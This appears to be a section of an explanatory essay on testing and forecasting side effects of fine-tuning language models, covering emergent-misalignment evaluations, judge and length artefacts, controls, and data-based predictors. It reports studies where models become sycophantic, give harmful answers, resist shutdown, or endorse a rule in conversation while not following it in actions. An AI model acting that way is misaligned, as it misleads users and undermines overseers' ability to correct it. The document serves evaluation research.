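Testing only equal pairs can easily mislead the tester. In the training context, the conditional rule and the strong wide bias both score 98%. Averaging over the three contexts doesn't help much, because the conditional rule then scores 74% and the weak wide bias 73%. These two differ more on the worse pairs, where they average 30% and 12%. The Bioalignment prompts cover only one of the nine groups, because they all concern engineering and make the options equally plausible.

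The problem is worse if the tester records only the model's most likely answer, because the weak and strong wide biases then both pick the favoured option on every equal pair. If the favoured option always comes first, a fair weigher that breaks ties by taking the first option would look the same. Testers should swap the order of the options and record probabilities or repeated answers.

The table leaves out the pairs in which the favoured option is better by 3, because all four models choose it at least 95% of the time. Those pairs still help detect a loss of judgement. Suppose training adds no bias to a model but halves its sensitivity to quality. It would choose the much worse option 18% of the time, more often than the model with the weak wide bias. But it would choose the much better option only 82% of the time, compared with 98% for the biased model.

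Percentages can also make a constant bias seem to vary. A weak, wide bias makes the model choose the favoured option 23 percentage points more often when the two options are equally good, but only 7 points more often when the favoured option is worse. On the score scale, the increase is 1 in both cases. Testers should therefore convert the results from before and after training to scores, and then subtract.

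Detecting small effects takes many prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting the weak wide bias at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 70 independent equal pairs both before and after training. With the worse pairs, the tester would need about 230. Asking one question 50 times measures the answer to that question more precisely but gives little information about the rest of the context.

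### Near contexts and averages

A tester who doesn't use prompts that resemble the training context may mistake a hidden preference for an absent one. *ContextLift* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data about security, law or medicine gave misaligned answers to general questions 34% to 38% of the time. Mixing in general safety data reduced this to between 1.9% and 5.6%. But adding a single sentence that named the training domain during testing raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

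Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in the models trained on poisonous fish recipes. Questions related to the sea produced misaligned answers, and did so more often when harmful recipes made up a larger share of the data. Generic questions produced none whether that share was 10%, 20% or 30%, so they could not detect this difference.

Three contexts may still be too few, because the preference may apply in a context nobody thought to test. *Predictive Data Debugging*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own method, reports on preference training with a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. The company expected the model to become more sycophantic, but its tests showed almost no overall change. Sycophancy had increased in response to pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, where the trained model praised the user and the original model had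 answered neutrally. Averaging over many subjects would hide an effect like this.

### Controls

One control is a set of questions whose answers should stay the same after training, such as Graham and colleagues' questions about jigsaw puzzles. If training a preference for biology also changes those answers, it may have made the model more erratic or more opinionated in general. Another control is a second model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless text.

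Comparison with a model trained on harmless data matters because a positive result on the usual test for emergent misalignment doesn't by itself show that harmful data caused it. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that versions of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on several real, benign datasets also showed emergent misalignment under the method used in earlier work.

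In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into their definition of a side effect. They measured each of 16 failures, such as sycophancy or deception, with 200 multiple-choice questions that each had exactly one misaligned answer. A model answered every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. They counted a failure as emerging only if the increase was statistically significant and exceeded the model's usual drift after harmless training. With 200 paired questions, even shifts too small to matter could have been statistically significant.

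Forced choices of this kind don't require another model to judge the answers. This removes one source of error, since a judge's scores depend on its instructions and on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied that threshold from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the trends from before to after fine-tuning stayed consistent across models and tasks. Comparing rates before and after fine-tuning is therefore safer than relying on a single rate.

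Forced choices also have weaknesses. They offer the model an option it might never produce on its own. In addition, a damaged model that answers at random will pick the one misaligned answer out of four 25% of the time. If the original model picked it 2% of the time, the damage would look like a large new preference. The prompts with a clearly better option help rule this out.

The test should cover recommendations and actions as well as opinions. A tester could ask one copy of a Bioaligned model for the probability that each solution will work, ask another copy which solution to buy, and let a third place the order. A model's opinions, recommendations and actions can be inconsistent. Baines and colleagues' model, for example, continued to endorse the Charter in conversation but stopped following it when assigning crews.

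### The length of prompts and answers

In the standard test of emergent misalignment, a judge model scores answers to eight short questions. Two findings from 2026 suggest that this test partly measures something other than misalignment. First, *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that the results are sensitive to question length, which makes remedies harder to compare.

Prompt length can also distort a comparison between contexts. A near prompt is often a far prompt with a sentence added, so the two differ in length as well as subject. Testers can control for this by adding an irrelevant sentence of equal length to the far prompt. This control is worthwhile because even random tokens changed Li and colleagues' harm scores considerably.

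The length of the training answers matters too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. They took 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned. It then seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

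The safe answers in the researchers' data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparently rapid recovery from so few examples largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training could make the model misaligned again.

The study doesn't establish how length produced the effect. The judge may have given better scores to longer answers. Or the model may have learned to associate harmful advice with short answers. Training on long answers would then have moved the model away from short answers without removing the preference. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could ask the supposedly recovered model for short answers and see whether the harmful advice returns.

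Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may overestimate how robust emergent misalignment is, but they say their results don't imply it is absent. They reproduced the initial misalignment, though in only one model. They also found no strong effect on a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. The broad misbehaviour was mostly harmful answers to harmless questions, a limit on its scope that they would not have found using the eight questions alone.

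These artefacts weaken some claims about breadth more than others. Saying that a model is misaligned 20% of the time means little without the prompts, the judge and the threshold. A claim that a remedy has eliminated the misalignment is also weak if it rests on the eight questions. Comparisons between two models on identical prompts are more reliable, if the models' training answers are similar in length. Woodruff's comparison of popular and unpopular tastes is therefore more informative than the misalignment rate for unpopular tastes alone.

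Puri and Prakash's reward models provide stronger evidence of broad scope, because they scored fixed pairs of answers. They wrote no answers that could vary in length or that a judge had to rate. Prompt and response length are therefore unlikely to explain why the preference for harmful answers spread so far beyond medicine.

### Predicting the effect before training

A developer would prefer to know the scope before training the model. Distance in the model's representation is one guide, though a rough one for individual answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to imitate the effect of training instead. They averaged the original model's activations over the training data and added the result to its activations on a test question:

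new activation = original activation + α × average activation on the training data

The number α sets how strongly the training data influence the answer. The researchers applied this method to data that seemed unrelated to four targets but could shift a model's preferences towards them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target when asked for a favourite animal, leader or place.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
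|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but only about a sixth of the change on the score scale. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the preference almost vanished. The researchers reported the best result over a range of α values, so a developer who had to fix α in advance might get less accurate predictions. All the questions asked directly for a favourite, so even a perfect prediction would have covered only one context.

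Goodfire claims much greater accuracy, saying that its predictions of which behaviours preference training will amplify or suppress account for 90% of the variation in what models learn. The method runs the dataset through the original model and identifies the concepts active in each example. The method located the sycophancy about physics, so it can find some narrow effects that a general test misses. Goodfire sells a product based on the method, so independent tests would make the figure easier to trust.

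*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt predictions based on similarity alone. The researchers pushed three models towards each of 67 behaviours by changing their activations, without any training, and measured the effects on the other behaviours. These effects were often asymmetric. Pushing a model towards one behaviour could change a second behaviour even when pushing it towards the second did not change the first. An ordinary distance between two behaviours is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this asymmetry. The effects were still largely predictable from the model's unsteered representations. Whether fine-tuning produces the same asymmetries is an open question.

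### Forecasts from reading the data

Chen and colleagues tested whether an AI system could predict side effects by reading the training data. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would cause a particular failure. The main measure, on which guessing scores 0.5, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it did not.

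Frontier models given only a prompt scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while the researchers' own system scored 0.801. In that system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages the failure in question and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure usually emerges and how often the original model already shows it. The statistical model relies almost entirely on the breadth rating, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. We would expect this on the speaker view, since a bad character should misbehave in many ways.

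The *Brier score* measures how much the forecasts leave unexplained. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that gave 22% every time would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. The system scored 0.134, which is roughly a fifth lower.

The researchers then used the system's signals to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data. This often reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear. With GPT-4.1, filtering reduced the increase in misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09, with overlapping error bars. The forecasts may therefore be partly specific to forced choices. The study also covered only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 examples.

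### Datasets with unexpected side effects

The largest collection of test cases comes from Transluce, an AI research organisation. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary training data to varying degrees but each induce one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the 19th century or recommending academic careers. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

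The researchers asked 21 people who work in machine learning to read examples from a selection of 64 datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would induce. Many datasets induced several behaviours, so the main scoring accepted any of them, which raised the success rate of random guessing to 50%. The table also gives stricter scores that count only the target behaviour as correct.

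| Forecaster | Any induced behaviour accepted | Only the target accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did better than the researchers under both rules, but its 86% score under the looser rule overstates how well it could connect data with effects. When it missed the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 43 of the 64 datasets happened to induce. A forecaster that gave this answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored at least 67% and beaten the human average. The model's 57% score under the stricter rule is better evidence of its ability.

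Neither figure measures how predictable ordinary training is, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects were hard to foresee and chose the 64 to cover a range of difficulty. All the datasets are synthetic and much smaller than the ones companies use, and many of the effects are modest.

The collection shows how hard side effects are to define. The researchers retrained a small model on 540 datasets from an extended version of the collection, which covers 18 behaviours. Of the datasets that again induced their target behaviour, 96% also induced at least one other, and on average they induced four others. Training on ordinary data was enough to pass the original threshold for some behaviours, so the extended version uses a stricter threshold based on 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data.

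Only 66% of the 540 datasets passed the stricter threshold for their target again after retraining. Most of the datasets that failed had weak effects to begin with. For such datasets, a forecast of one training run can be wrong even if the forecaster understands the data perfectly, so a probability over many runs would be more useful.

Most effects carried over to other models. About 72% of the datasets in the original collection induced their target in all five other models tested, which were from the Llama and Qwen families. The share was 84% for datasets whose effects all three AI forecasters predicted, and 53% for datasets that all three got wrong. The most surprising effects therefore seem to depend more on the particular model, and reading the data may never be enough to predict them.

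### What predictors have yet to show

Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common is easier than predicting its scope. A good method would predict the result for each of the nine groups in the context-by-quality test before training, including the groups where nothing should change. It should distinguish a weak preference that applies everywhere from a strong one confined to engineering, even when both produce the same average. None of these studies scored its predictions this way, and most of the behaviours they examined are harmful traits with no equivalent of a clearly worse option.

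The predictor would also need to account for the training procedure. A predictor that uses only the dataset must give the same prediction whichever layers the developer updates, so it will sometimes be wrong if that choice changes the scope, as Mukherjee and colleagues found it did. The choice of optimiser may also change the scope.

Developers would probably benefit most from predicting how changes to the data would affect the model. Before paying for a thousand new examples, they could ask whether fifty medical cases in which the biological option loses would also correct the model's advice on nutrition. A method that accurately predicts the effect of the original dataset could still fail at this, because it would have to predict how far the model generalises from each correction. To test a method fairly, developers would record its forecasts in advance, as Terry did for sports teams, and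 then train one model with the extra examples and one without.
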